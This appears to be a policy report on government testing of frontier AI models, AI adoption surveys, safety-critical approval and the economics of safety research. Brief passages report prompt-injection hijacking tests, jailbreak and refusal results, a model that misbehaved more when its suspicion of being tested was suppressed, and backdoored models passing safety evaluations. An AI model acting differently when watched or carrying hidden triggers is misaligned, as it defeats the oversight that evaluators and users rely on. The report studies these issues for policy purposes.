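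In a May evaluation, CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times (10^(460/400)) those of the DeepSeek model. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that the DeepSeek model has an even chance of solving.

Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It was probably the best open model at its release, but Z.ai had overstated how close the model was to Anthropic's newest ones. A combined rating treats a task that is hard for one model as hard for all of them, so a company that wants a model for one job should look at the test most similar to that job.

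CAISI also tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused the ten tasks in which testers asked it to build a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. These results understate how easy misuse would be, because anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can remove its tendency to refuse.

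The most useful finding for ordinary businesses, such as a company that wants an AI agent to read its email, was about hijacking. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document to make an agent do something its owner did not ask for. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind, and none worked on GLM-5.2. When the testers used software to design new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as closed American ones.

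Scores can depend on how testers set up a model. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Its ExploitBench score was 21.4% in this assessment and 24% in the later joint report on Kimi K3.

### The American testing centre in 2026

The Biden administration founded the centre, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice, first as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second change came after Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order.

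The centre receives $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 budget at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer still credits the centre with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on aligning models with human intentions.

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. The publication *Transformer* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary. Khanna (2026),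 the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that the White House had forced out both men. The head of NIST took over as acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of them. Officials were increasingly worried that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre could still test models and share results within government.

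The halt was not complete. CAISI (2026) published the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. Both covered Chinese models but left out how far those models repeat their government's views, a subject the centre used to report on. In November 2025 CAISI had found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, and with 7% in English. Khanna pointed out that the administration had told the centre, in its own AI plan, to do this research and publish it where appropriate.

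By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which cites two former officials. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring more money and influence to the centre, whose tests counted for little in June.

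A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the centre in law and make it harder for a president to abolish. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. He admitted that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer explains that a House rule capped the figure at $20 million. Like the CREATE AI Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

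### Classified tests under Executive Order 14409

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave other agencies the main role in testing models' hacking abilities. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) describes the process. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to create classified tests of hacking ability. They also had to decide how well a model must do on these tests to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA, the Pentagon's agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models meet that threshold.

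Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners can use their early access to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the model.

Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no power to require a licence or permit for a model. But the government can still pressure a company. Less than four weeks after Trump signed the order, OpenAI confirmed it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration. OpenAI called the limited release the best way to work towards wider access, but said such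 a process should not become the long-term default.

The main criticism of the order's design is that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake (Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The government may delay ordinary models needlessly if the threshold is too low, or overlook a dangerous one if it is too high. A developer might suspect a mistake, but the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, as Budd (2026) explains in a letter to the White House.

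Liu proposes giving the checking to research centres that the government funds but outsiders run, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They already do classified work and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. They would be less independent of the NSA, because the Pentagon pays for most of their work, but they could still catch technical mistakes. An additional check would take time, and the government has at most 30 days.

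Liu also objects that the order contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A hospital or a small electricity company cannot tell whether it would qualify. Because early access lets a company strengthen its defences before its competitors can, choosing partners without explanation also invites suspicion of favouritism.

### Auditors by New Year and a quarterly survey

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 gives companies more of the work. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not said how it would check whether they kept their promises, according to ABC News. In December the administration set some deadlines. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external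 auditor*. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. This need not be a serious problem, because an auditor can begin by learning how a company works. But it gives companies more room to pick lenient auditors, since nobody will have settled what an audit must cover. The accord may also produce more knowledge about frontier models without giving the government much of it, because the companies would pay for the audits and officials would learn from them only if somebody passed on the results.

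The quarterly survey that Frazier and Rozenshtein propose would give officials information directly. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies for national defence, by subpoena if necessary, and makes wilful refusal a crime. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to order developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 before any rule took effect.

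A survey could also cover incidents involving models that companies use only internally. Asking about them every quarter would have given OpenAI a deadline for disclosing the Medicare breach.

However, a survey can only collect what companies already know. A developer that has never tested its model for a certain weakness has nothing to report about it. The government would need to request specific tests, which requires officials who know which ones to request and have time to read the results.

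### Britain's larger institute

UK AISI has far more money than its American counterpart, CAISI. ABC News says CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British budget, and Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's $15 million. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million a year. It also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

American developers let UK AISI test their models. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, its American counterpart. This is good evidence that UK AISI does useful work but weaker evidence that CAISI does not, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately and developers choose what to include in these documents.

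Much of UK AISI's influence seems to come from its connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These connections mean its staff can get findings to the people responsible for defending British networks, whereas their American counterparts might first have to persuade presidential advisers.

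UK AISI's joint work on Kimi K3 also included ExploitBench. The model never ran its own code on a target, the most serious kind of attack in the test, while the strongest models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. In December, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

### What a state can find out

Intelligence agencies know things about attackers that companies do not. An agency may know which weaknesses a foreign government is using against American power companies, or which step in making a weapon has held up a terrorist group. It can then test whether a model helps exploit those weaknesses or complete that step. A developer working from public information might test the wrong step, and the government could not easily correct the developer without revealing a secret. This is the best reason for classified testing,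 which companies cannot do alone however much they spend.

Comparing models from different companies is less clearly a job for government, since Google and Gray Swan have published comparisons. But testers at a rival company can usually test only the version on sale. CAISI compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their outer safeguards turned off, which neither company would readily let a competitor do.

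According to DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months before it. CAISI found that it was closer to an American model released eight months before it, partly because CAISI used tests that DeepSeek's report did not include. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well.

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argues for independent testing, saying that safety claims still depend "entirely" on tests by companies or testers they have chosen. That goes too far, given what CAISI and UK AISI have published. But both need developers' cooperation to test a closed model before release, and a developer may be less helpful to testers who have embarrassed it. Governments are most independent when they test open models, because they can download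 the models.

Public testers are also under pressure to please their government. When NIST published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed that "American AI dominates". In 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but since the June halt the centre's reports on individual models have covered only Chinese ones, with American scores for comparison. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and the influence of outside interests undermine trust in the administration's oversight of AI.

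Still, the published evaluations are fairer than Lutnick's remark might suggest. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and it praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Those findings could persuade an American company to choose a Chinese model. The greater danger is probably that the government will choose not to run some tests or publish some results, because outsiders cannot see what it left out.

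Thin staffing makes it hard for government testers to be both quick and thorough. CAISI published its full assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after the model's release and a day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which turned out to be better at hacking than GLM-5.2. CAISI and UK AISI published a report on Kimi K3 within a week, but based its overall hacking rating on a single test of 41 tasks. With more staff, they could have run more tests at once. Even so, public reports will often describe models that others have already overtaken, so testers would do more good by working with developers before release.

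These tests provide little evidence of how reliably models do ordinary work. CAISI's programming tests are the closest to work a company might give a model. CAISI did not test how often GLM-5.2 makes mistakes in insurance claims or medical records, and has little reason to, given its security mission.

### Secret results and outside users

The administration finished its framework for testing models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents. In November the administration declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

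Secret findings can still support deployment inside government. An army unit does not need to read a test report if it trusts the agency that approved the model. Trusted partners can also benefit if officials share the results with them. If the government tells a developer about a fault and the developer fixes it, the model becomes safer for everyone else too, although buyers have no new reason to believe that it is safer.

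Suppose that 10 of 100 new models have a serious fault, and that a government test catches 80% of such faults before release. Developers submit half the models, including five of the faulty ones. The test catches four of those five, and their developers hold them back. The other 46 tested models go on sale, and one of them is faulty, so a buyer who knows that a model has passed the test faces a risk of about 2% of getting a faulty one.

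If the government keeps secret which models it tested, buyers must choose among 96 models, six of them faulty, so the risk of picking a faulty one is about 6%. That is lower than 10%, but almost three times the risk for a model known to have passed. Buyers cannot work out either risk unless the government also discloses that the test catches 80% of faults. Without that information, a hospital that wanted to use one of these models would have to repeat the test at its own expense or take the government's word for it.

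The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish the results. CAISI already does this with PortBench, and in July 2026 NIST announced a platform that grades models in selected areas using data only NIST holds, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that its findings also help private researchers and companies. He also supported the NSA's role, so he evidently sees no conflict between classified testing and public reports.

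Publishing test results can help attackers. When CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to build an attack, it warned possible victims but also told criminals about a free tool. With a closed model, officials could give the developer time to fix such a weakness before publishing. They cannot recall an open model, so withholding the results would protect people only until attackers tried the model themselves.

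For most businesses, the classified hacking tests matter less than CAISI's published reports. A bank would want to know whether a hidden instruction in an applicant's email can take control of a model, and how the model compares with its rivals on cost and programming ability. CAISI was publishing this kind of information until the summer of 2026.

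## Whether better understanding leads to wider use

Better knowledge of frontier systems leads to wider use only where people are holding back because they lack that knowledge. A bank, for example, can read a public report on a model's faults and still decide that it has no use for the model. How often a lack of knowledge holds people back depends a lot on what they want the AI to do and how much harm a mistake would do them.

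People who think wide use decides which country leads in AI often cite Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. His work gives good reason to care about deployment, but much less support for the claim that understanding has to come first.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users through a whole economy. Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and prompt further inventions. Ding thinks most of the gains from such a technology come late, because it takes decades to change how ordinary firms work, and that the country that spreads it furthest benefits most, even if another country invented it. Many other writers on great powers assume that a country gets ahead by dominating new industries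 while they are young and profitable.

Suppose a technology raises the output of any firm that adopts it by 10%. Country A invents it, but after 20 years only a fifth of A's economy uses it, which makes A about 2% richer. Country B copies it five years late but spreads it to three-fifths of its economy, which makes B about 6% richer.

Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) recounts Ding's historical cases from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. He traces Britain's lead in the first industrial revolution to its many workers with mechanical skills more than to its famous inventors. In the late 19th century, Germany was ahead of the United States in invention. But the United States trained more chemical engineers, who applied European discoveries in one industry after another, according to Schneider and Mittelsteadt's summary of the argument in *The Key To Winning The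 Global AI Race*. A century later, many people expected Japan's electronics industry to carry it past the United States. It didn't, Ding argues, because the United States trained more software and hardware engineers, so computers spread further through its economy.

Electricity took more than five decades to transform manufacturing productivity. Workers had to learn new skills, factory owners had to rearrange their buildings, and engineers had to develop the steam turbine before utilities could generate power centrally.

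Three industrial revolutions make a small sample, and the winners had other advantages, such as America's size. The theory applies to AI only if AI turns out to be a general-purpose technology, and Ding admits that forecasts of this kind are speculative. AI may spread faster than electricity did, because a model can do some of the installation work, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's records.

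In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that a country can be good at innovation and poor at diffusion. He said China was far from being a science and technology superpower when judged by its capacity for diffusion. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argues that American security officials wrongly picture a sprint that will end within a few years, when one country becomes the first to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. He wants the United States to prepare for a marathon, with a national strategy for spreading AI through the economy.

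In Ding's history, the winners differed from the losers in their skills and in the institutions that taught them. Governments paid for much of that schooling, so the history supports public spending, but mostly on education. A country could follow it by training a million people to use models that no scientist can explain. Ding's theory can hold even if ignorance of a technology's limits is not the bottleneck to its wider use.

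Frazier and Rozenshtein could reply that knowing a technology's limits is part of the skill of using it, just as a chemical engineer has to know when a reaction will run out of control. That is a fair point, and their thesis would then add to Ding's the claim that the scarcest skill is knowing when to rely on AI. Surveys of firms can test that claim, at least roughly, though Ding's history can't.

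### Why firms do not use AI

Estimates of the share of American firms that use AI range from 18% to 78%, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Part of the difference arises because the low figure counts every firm equally, while the high one weights firms by their number of employees.

The 18% figure comes from the Census Bureau, which added detailed questions about AI to its regular business survey in the winter of 2025–26. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 firms responded, a response rate of around 10%. The bureau asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months why they had none. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026) gives the main answers from firms in that state, where AI use is close to the national average.

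Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a telephone survey of 3,500 firms with at least five employees, conducted between February and May 2025. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* reports that firms not yet using AI were asked, "Which factors, if any, prevent you from adopting AI in your organisation?" Firms already using AI were asked what had prevented them in the past. Both surveys let a firm give several reasons. A dash in the table means there is no figure for that reason.

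| Reason | British firms | North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| No use for it, or not applicable | 71% | 63% |
| Lack of skills, expertise or knowledge | 60% | – |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | – | 22% |
| Lack of skilled staff | – | 6% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | – |
| Cost | 23% | 7% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | – |
| Privacy or security | – | 22% |
| Complex or missing data | 21% | – |
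| Technology not mature enough | – | 13% |

In both surveys, the most common answer is that the firm has no use for AI. The closest answer to a doubt about reliability, offered only in the American survey, is that the technology is not mature enough. Firms with no plans to use AI made up 56% of all firms in North Carolina, so only about 7% of all firms there had no plans and gave this as a reason. The British survey did not offer an answer about reliability, which is a serious gap, although only 5% of firms gave an answer that was not on the list.

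The 22% who lacked knowledge may not be better evidence for Frazier and Rozenshtein. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* says they lacked knowledge about what AI can do, and other people already know most of what an owner in that position needs to hear. A demonstration by another firm in the same trade would probably help her more than research into a model's inner workings.

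DSIT describes ethical concerns as the most significant barrier because 80% of the firms that had such concerns rated them significant, but few firms had them. Multiplying the share of firms that reported each barrier by the share of those that rated it significant gives about 18% of all British firms for ethical concerns, 36% for lack of skills and 44% for having no use for AI.

Of the 219 British firms that were planning to adopt AI, 43% said unclear regulation was a barrier, compared with 28% of all firms. Since these firms are closest to using AI, clearer law might widen its use sooner than better science would.

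British firms have since taken up AI quickly. In June 2026, 38,637 firms responded to a survey by the Office for National Statistics. Among those with ten or more employees, about 35% used AI, up from about 12% in late 2023, and 41% said nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption in the previous three months. Lack of expertise was among the most common barriers, affecting about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees. Cost was a barrier for 7% to 14% of firms, depending on their size.

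These surveys exclude sectors where reliability probably matters most. Both DSIT and the ONS left out public administration and defence. DSIT also left out health and education, while the ONS left out finance and public health care and education. The answer "no use for AI" can also reflect doubts about reliability. For example, a shopkeeper who assumes that a chatbot would give customers wrong prices may answer that AI doesn't suit the business.

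### Shallow use and the cost of checking

Reliability may affect how deeply firms use AI more than whether they use it. Only 10% of the British firms using AI told the ONS that they used it extensively. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of American firms using AI confined it to three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. In a Bank of Canada (2026) survey of 314 business leaders, 70% used AI in a typical week, but far fewer firms used it in production.

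Many analysts blame the limited use of AI on the work of fitting it into an organisation. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption Gap* points out that few AI systems outside software development work without adaptation, and that industrial firms often need heavily customised ones. Brookings argues that lasting adoption depends mainly on whether firms have the organisation and other investments needed to use models well. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues the same about government offices, where officials have to change their routines, share data and settle who is accountable for decisions. The paper draws on existing research and offers no new data.

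Knowing where a model fails can make it more useful by reducing the time people spend checking its output. In DSIT's survey, 67% of firms using AI said that its output received significant human input or checking. Suppose a clerk needs 60 minutes to write a report by hand. If a model drafts it in 5 minutes and she spends 30 checking it, she saves 25 minutes. If she knew that the model's mistakes nearly always involve dates and sums, she could check only those in 10 minutes and save 45 minutes with the same model.

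So knowledge about faults probably increases use, even in an office. But a firm can gain much of this knowledge by recording the mistakes it catches, and developers also have a commercial reason to supply it. Public money would add most where many small firms do the same job and none handles enough cases to see the pattern in the mistakes.

### A billion users without a guarantee

More than a billion people have started using AI without any public body assuring them that it was dependable. By November 2025, 41% of the American labour force used generative AI, according to the Federal Reserve. In Britain, 55% of employees used AI for work or education by mid-2026. Many workers started using AI before their employers did. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of American firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. NSF's *AI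 Ready America Workshop Report* also found that front-line practitioners were adopting AI ahead of their institutions.

Using AI for a task is worthwhile if it saves more than the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error. If a model saves $5 on a letter and a bad letter costs $20 to fix, the model is worth using as long as it gets fewer than one letter in four wrong. Anyone who tries a recent model can see that it does better than that, so knowing the precise error rate would not change the decision to use it.

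Suppose a hospital could save $50 on each prescription by letting a model check the dose without a pharmacist, and a missed overdose costs $1 million. The hospital comes out ahead only if the model misses an overdose less than once in 20,000 prescriptions. If the hospital knows only that the rate is between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000, it can't tell whether to use the model, and a better measurement could settle the question. *Humanity's First Exam* measured inconsistency in even the best models, which is a nuisance in a letter but could rule out this use.

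### Public trust

AI use has grown enormously since 2023, despite public distrust. That year, Schneider and Mittelsteadt cited polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of American voters believed that AI could cause a catastrophe and 72% wanted to slow AI down.

Much of the distrust has little to do with reliability. DSIT's researchers also held 100 longer interviews with British firms. People worried mostly about data security and wrong answers when discussing their own business, but about job losses, less human contact and too much dependence on AI when discussing society. A better test of a model's accuracy won't reassure someone who fears losing her job to it, and a good result might frighten her more.

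Most of the firms said their doubts had neither prevented nor delayed their use of AI. Firms that did not use it expressed more distrust, but often because they did not understand how it would work in their business. Trust and usefulness are hard to separate for these firms, since an owner who can't picture what a tool would do has little reason to trust it.

Public trust could still affect how widely AI is used, through politics. Schneider and Mittelsteadt feared that a worried public would support licensing AI, which they thought would raise prices and slow its spread. They therefore wanted the government to invest in AI safety, starting with openness about how companies train their models and what the models are for. Frazier and Rozenshtein propose a similar remedy, but to help buyers choose rather than to prevent bad laws.

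The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that public trust and safety will decide who succeeds. It also suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment, and attributes this to industrial policy, central coordination and the close integration of design with production. If that explanation is right, a country can deploy AI widely without first winning trust through better knowledge of the models.

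### Approval where a mistake can kill

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could harm people or the environment. To approve one, engineers normally define its job and operating conditions, list the ways it could cause harm, decide how often a failure would be tolerable, and gather evidence that the system stays below that rate. With conventional software, some of that evidence comes from tracing the program's rules. Engineers can't do this with a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data.

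In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute think tank, Carchidi (2026) argues that even the best language models should not run unsupervised where a failure would hurt someone. He says developers have not shown that the models' answers are accurate enough for such work, or that the same input will reliably produce the same output, and he considers both necessary.

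The Pentagon rates a technology's maturity on a scale of nine readiness levels. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research, 4 to 6 tests in increasingly realistic conditions, and 7 to 9 the steps from a working prototype in the field to final use. Carchidi cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who points out that drones had 30 years of sustained military research and development while generative AI had none. In her view, its developers cut short the middle levels, where they would have learned from early failures. She concludes that generative AI should have no part in controlling weapons.

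Testing could fill the gap in principle, but rare failures show up only in very long trials, and testers would have to run these under realistic conditions. If the developer then updates the model, testers can't be sure the result still holds. Medical regulators have faced a similar problem. Schneider and Mittelsteadt note that the US Food and Drug Administration designed its approval process for devices that stay the same. The agency proposed approving organisations that make medical software instead of examining each product separately.

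Interpretability would be most valuable here. If researchers could show why a model recommends a dose, and that it would reason the same way for other patients, a regulator could accept fewer trials. But Carchidi doubts that today's models can meet the standard. He wants the federal government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. On his view, understanding today's models better might mainly confirm that hospitals and power stations should wait for different ones.

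Waymo's driverless cars are a partial counterexample, since they already operate under licence in some American cities although nobody can fully explain the neural networks inside them. Limits on where the cars drive, and remote staff who can step in, seem to have made up for some of that ignorance, but they did not make up for all of it. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights in San Francisco, some of the cars stopped in the street, and Waymo halted operations for the day.

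Armed forces have had fatal accidents with software much simpler than frontier AI systems. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) attributes decades of investment in testing to incidents like these.

Military organisations usually restrict systems they don't fully trust. They may let a model read some intelligence files but not others, or draft a plan but not carry it out. CNAS argues that until recently AI's limited ability was the main obstacle to military use, and that lack of trust will become the main obstacle as models improve. A model that can analyse intelligence well is more useful if it can see more of it, so the military gives up more by restricting models as they improve.

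Ordinary tests may not provide that trust. On some tests for misaligned behaviour, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting it was being tested more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the previous version. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this suspicion, it misbehaved more. In another experiment, they trained models to behave harmfully only after a trigger, and the models passed standard safety evaluations. A military buyer would therefore want to know what happened during training as well as how the model scored.

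The military also needs behaviour that few other customers want. Developers train their models to be honest and helpful, but a military system may have to keep secrets from some of its own users or deceive an enemy, and do either only when authorised. Commercial research is unlikely to show how reliably a model can do this, so defence is one of the best cases for government understanding.

The Pentagon has not waited for better understanding. Its AI strategy of January 2026 accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is hard to reconcile with the National Security Commission on AI's warning that leaders will not adopt unpredictable systems. Leaders evidently will adopt them for at least some jobs if they are worried enough about a rival.

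### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon rejected one of the most capable American suppliers over a dispute that better tests would not have resolved. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

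The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

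CNAS traces the dispute partly to different views about how to handle unreliable or misaligned models in military work, so the state of knowledge had some bearing on it. Better evidence about how often a model picks the wrong target might have narrowed the disagreement over autonomous weapons. Evidence about the models could not settle whether a government should conduct mass surveillance of its own citizens, because that is not a question of fact.

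A perfect test would not have removed the worry about the supplier either, because the company could change the model afterwards. Research on detecting hidden changes might ease that worry, but a contract specifying which version the military runs and who may alter it might do so sooner.

### Knowledge that slows use, and use that produces knowledge

If the hospital in the example measured its model and found that it misses one overdose in 1,000, the hospital should keep the pharmacist. The country would have one fewer deployment to count but would be better off. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a real case in which testing delayed a release, and there is no reason to think such results will be rare.

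Some current users would also cut back if they knew more. A large British firm told DSIT's interviewers that its use of ChatGPT to save time needed no oversight. This is compatible with Frazier and Rozenshtein's view if they mean that knowledge leads to lasting use. A serious accident caused by careless use might set AI back further than an early warning would have. But that is a claim about the long run, and surveys of why firms are not using AI this year can't test it.

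Defenders of the market-only view can object that Frazier and Rozenshtein have the order wrong, because people learn how a technology fails mainly by using it. Factory owners learned how to arrange a building around electric motors by trying it. The same may be true of AI. IT Brief UK reports on research in which small British firms already using AI were far more optimistic about productivity than firms that were planning to adopt it or unsure. The researchers attribute the gap to experience, but it could equally arise because the firms that expected most from AI adopted it first.

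Wide use also exposes rare faults that laboratory tests would miss. If a model makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 10 million answers and the public asks it 100 million questions a day, it will make the mistake about ten times a day. But the people who receive those answers may not notice the mistakes or report them. A public body that collected reports and warned other users could add a lot to what a country knows, and would probably cost much less than predicting the mistakes.

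This way of learning is fine for letters and sales forecasts, where mistakes do little harm. Waymo learned something from San Francisco's power cut, and the harm was some blocked streets. A similar failure in a missile battery or an intensive care ward could kill people, so somebody has to learn as much as possible beforehand. For the missile battery, only the government can be the customer that insists on this.

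## Whether the spending would pay for itself

Learning how AI systems fail before they hurt anyone costs money that a government could spend on something else. When nobody can predict what a programme will achieve, analysts sometimes use a break-even analysis, in which they work out how much it would have to achieve to cover its cost and then ask whether that much is plausible. *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (RAND, March 2026) uses this method. According to the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), it examines whether a country could justify such an investment under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. RAND took a similar approach in an October 2025 report on preventing AI incidents, limiting their damage and responding to them.

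### The break-even condition

Ignoring interest for the moment, a research programme pays for itself if

s × L × T > C,

where s is the share of losses it prevents, L is the expected loss from AI failures each year, T is the number of years the effect lasts and C is the cost. If failures cost a country $10 billion a year and a $10 billion programme cuts that by 10%, it saves $1 billion a year and repays its cost in ten years.

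The $10 billion programme would cost about three times what the federal government spends on all AI research in a year. Spread over five years, it would cost $2 billion a year, more than six times the yearly cost of the neuro-symbolic research that Carchidi proposed for the New Lines Institute (2026).

A loss of $10 billion a year is also large, though not absurd. In 2024 a faulty update from the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and other businesses, and staff had to repair the machines by hand. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) puts the cost at more than $5 billion for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide. AI did not cause that failure, but two AI failures of that size a year would cost American firms the $10 billion in the example.

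Savings that arrive later are worth less than money spent now. The programme takes about 12 years to pay for itself at a discount rate of 3% a year, and about 18 years at 7%.

How long the knowledge stays useful matters more. If the yearly saving starts at $1 billion and shrinks by 20% a year as developers replace the models that researchers studied, total savings never exceed $5 billion and the programme never breaks even. Losses could also grow as more people use AI. If they grow by 20% a year and the programme keeps preventing a tenth of them, it breaks even in just over six years. Both effects favour research on testing methods, which can outlast any one model, over detailed studies of a single model.

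### Counting only what the programme adds

The share s should include only losses that private research would not have prevented. If companies would have achieved half of the 10% reduction without help, the programme saves $500 million a year and takes 20 years to break even. If they would have achieved all of it, but three years later, the programme adds only three years of savings, or $3 billion, and loses money.

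The market-only view is strongest on this question, because developers already have good reasons to fix faults that cost their customers money. The economic argument that firms underinvest in research doesn't establish how much they underinvest, and whether the spending breaks even depends on that amount. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the National Institutes of Health, whose research funding increased innovation in biotechnology without crowding out private investment. This precedent is encouraging, but a drug company can patent a medicine that grows out of public research, whereas an AI developer may have no similar way to profit from an explanation of why models fail.

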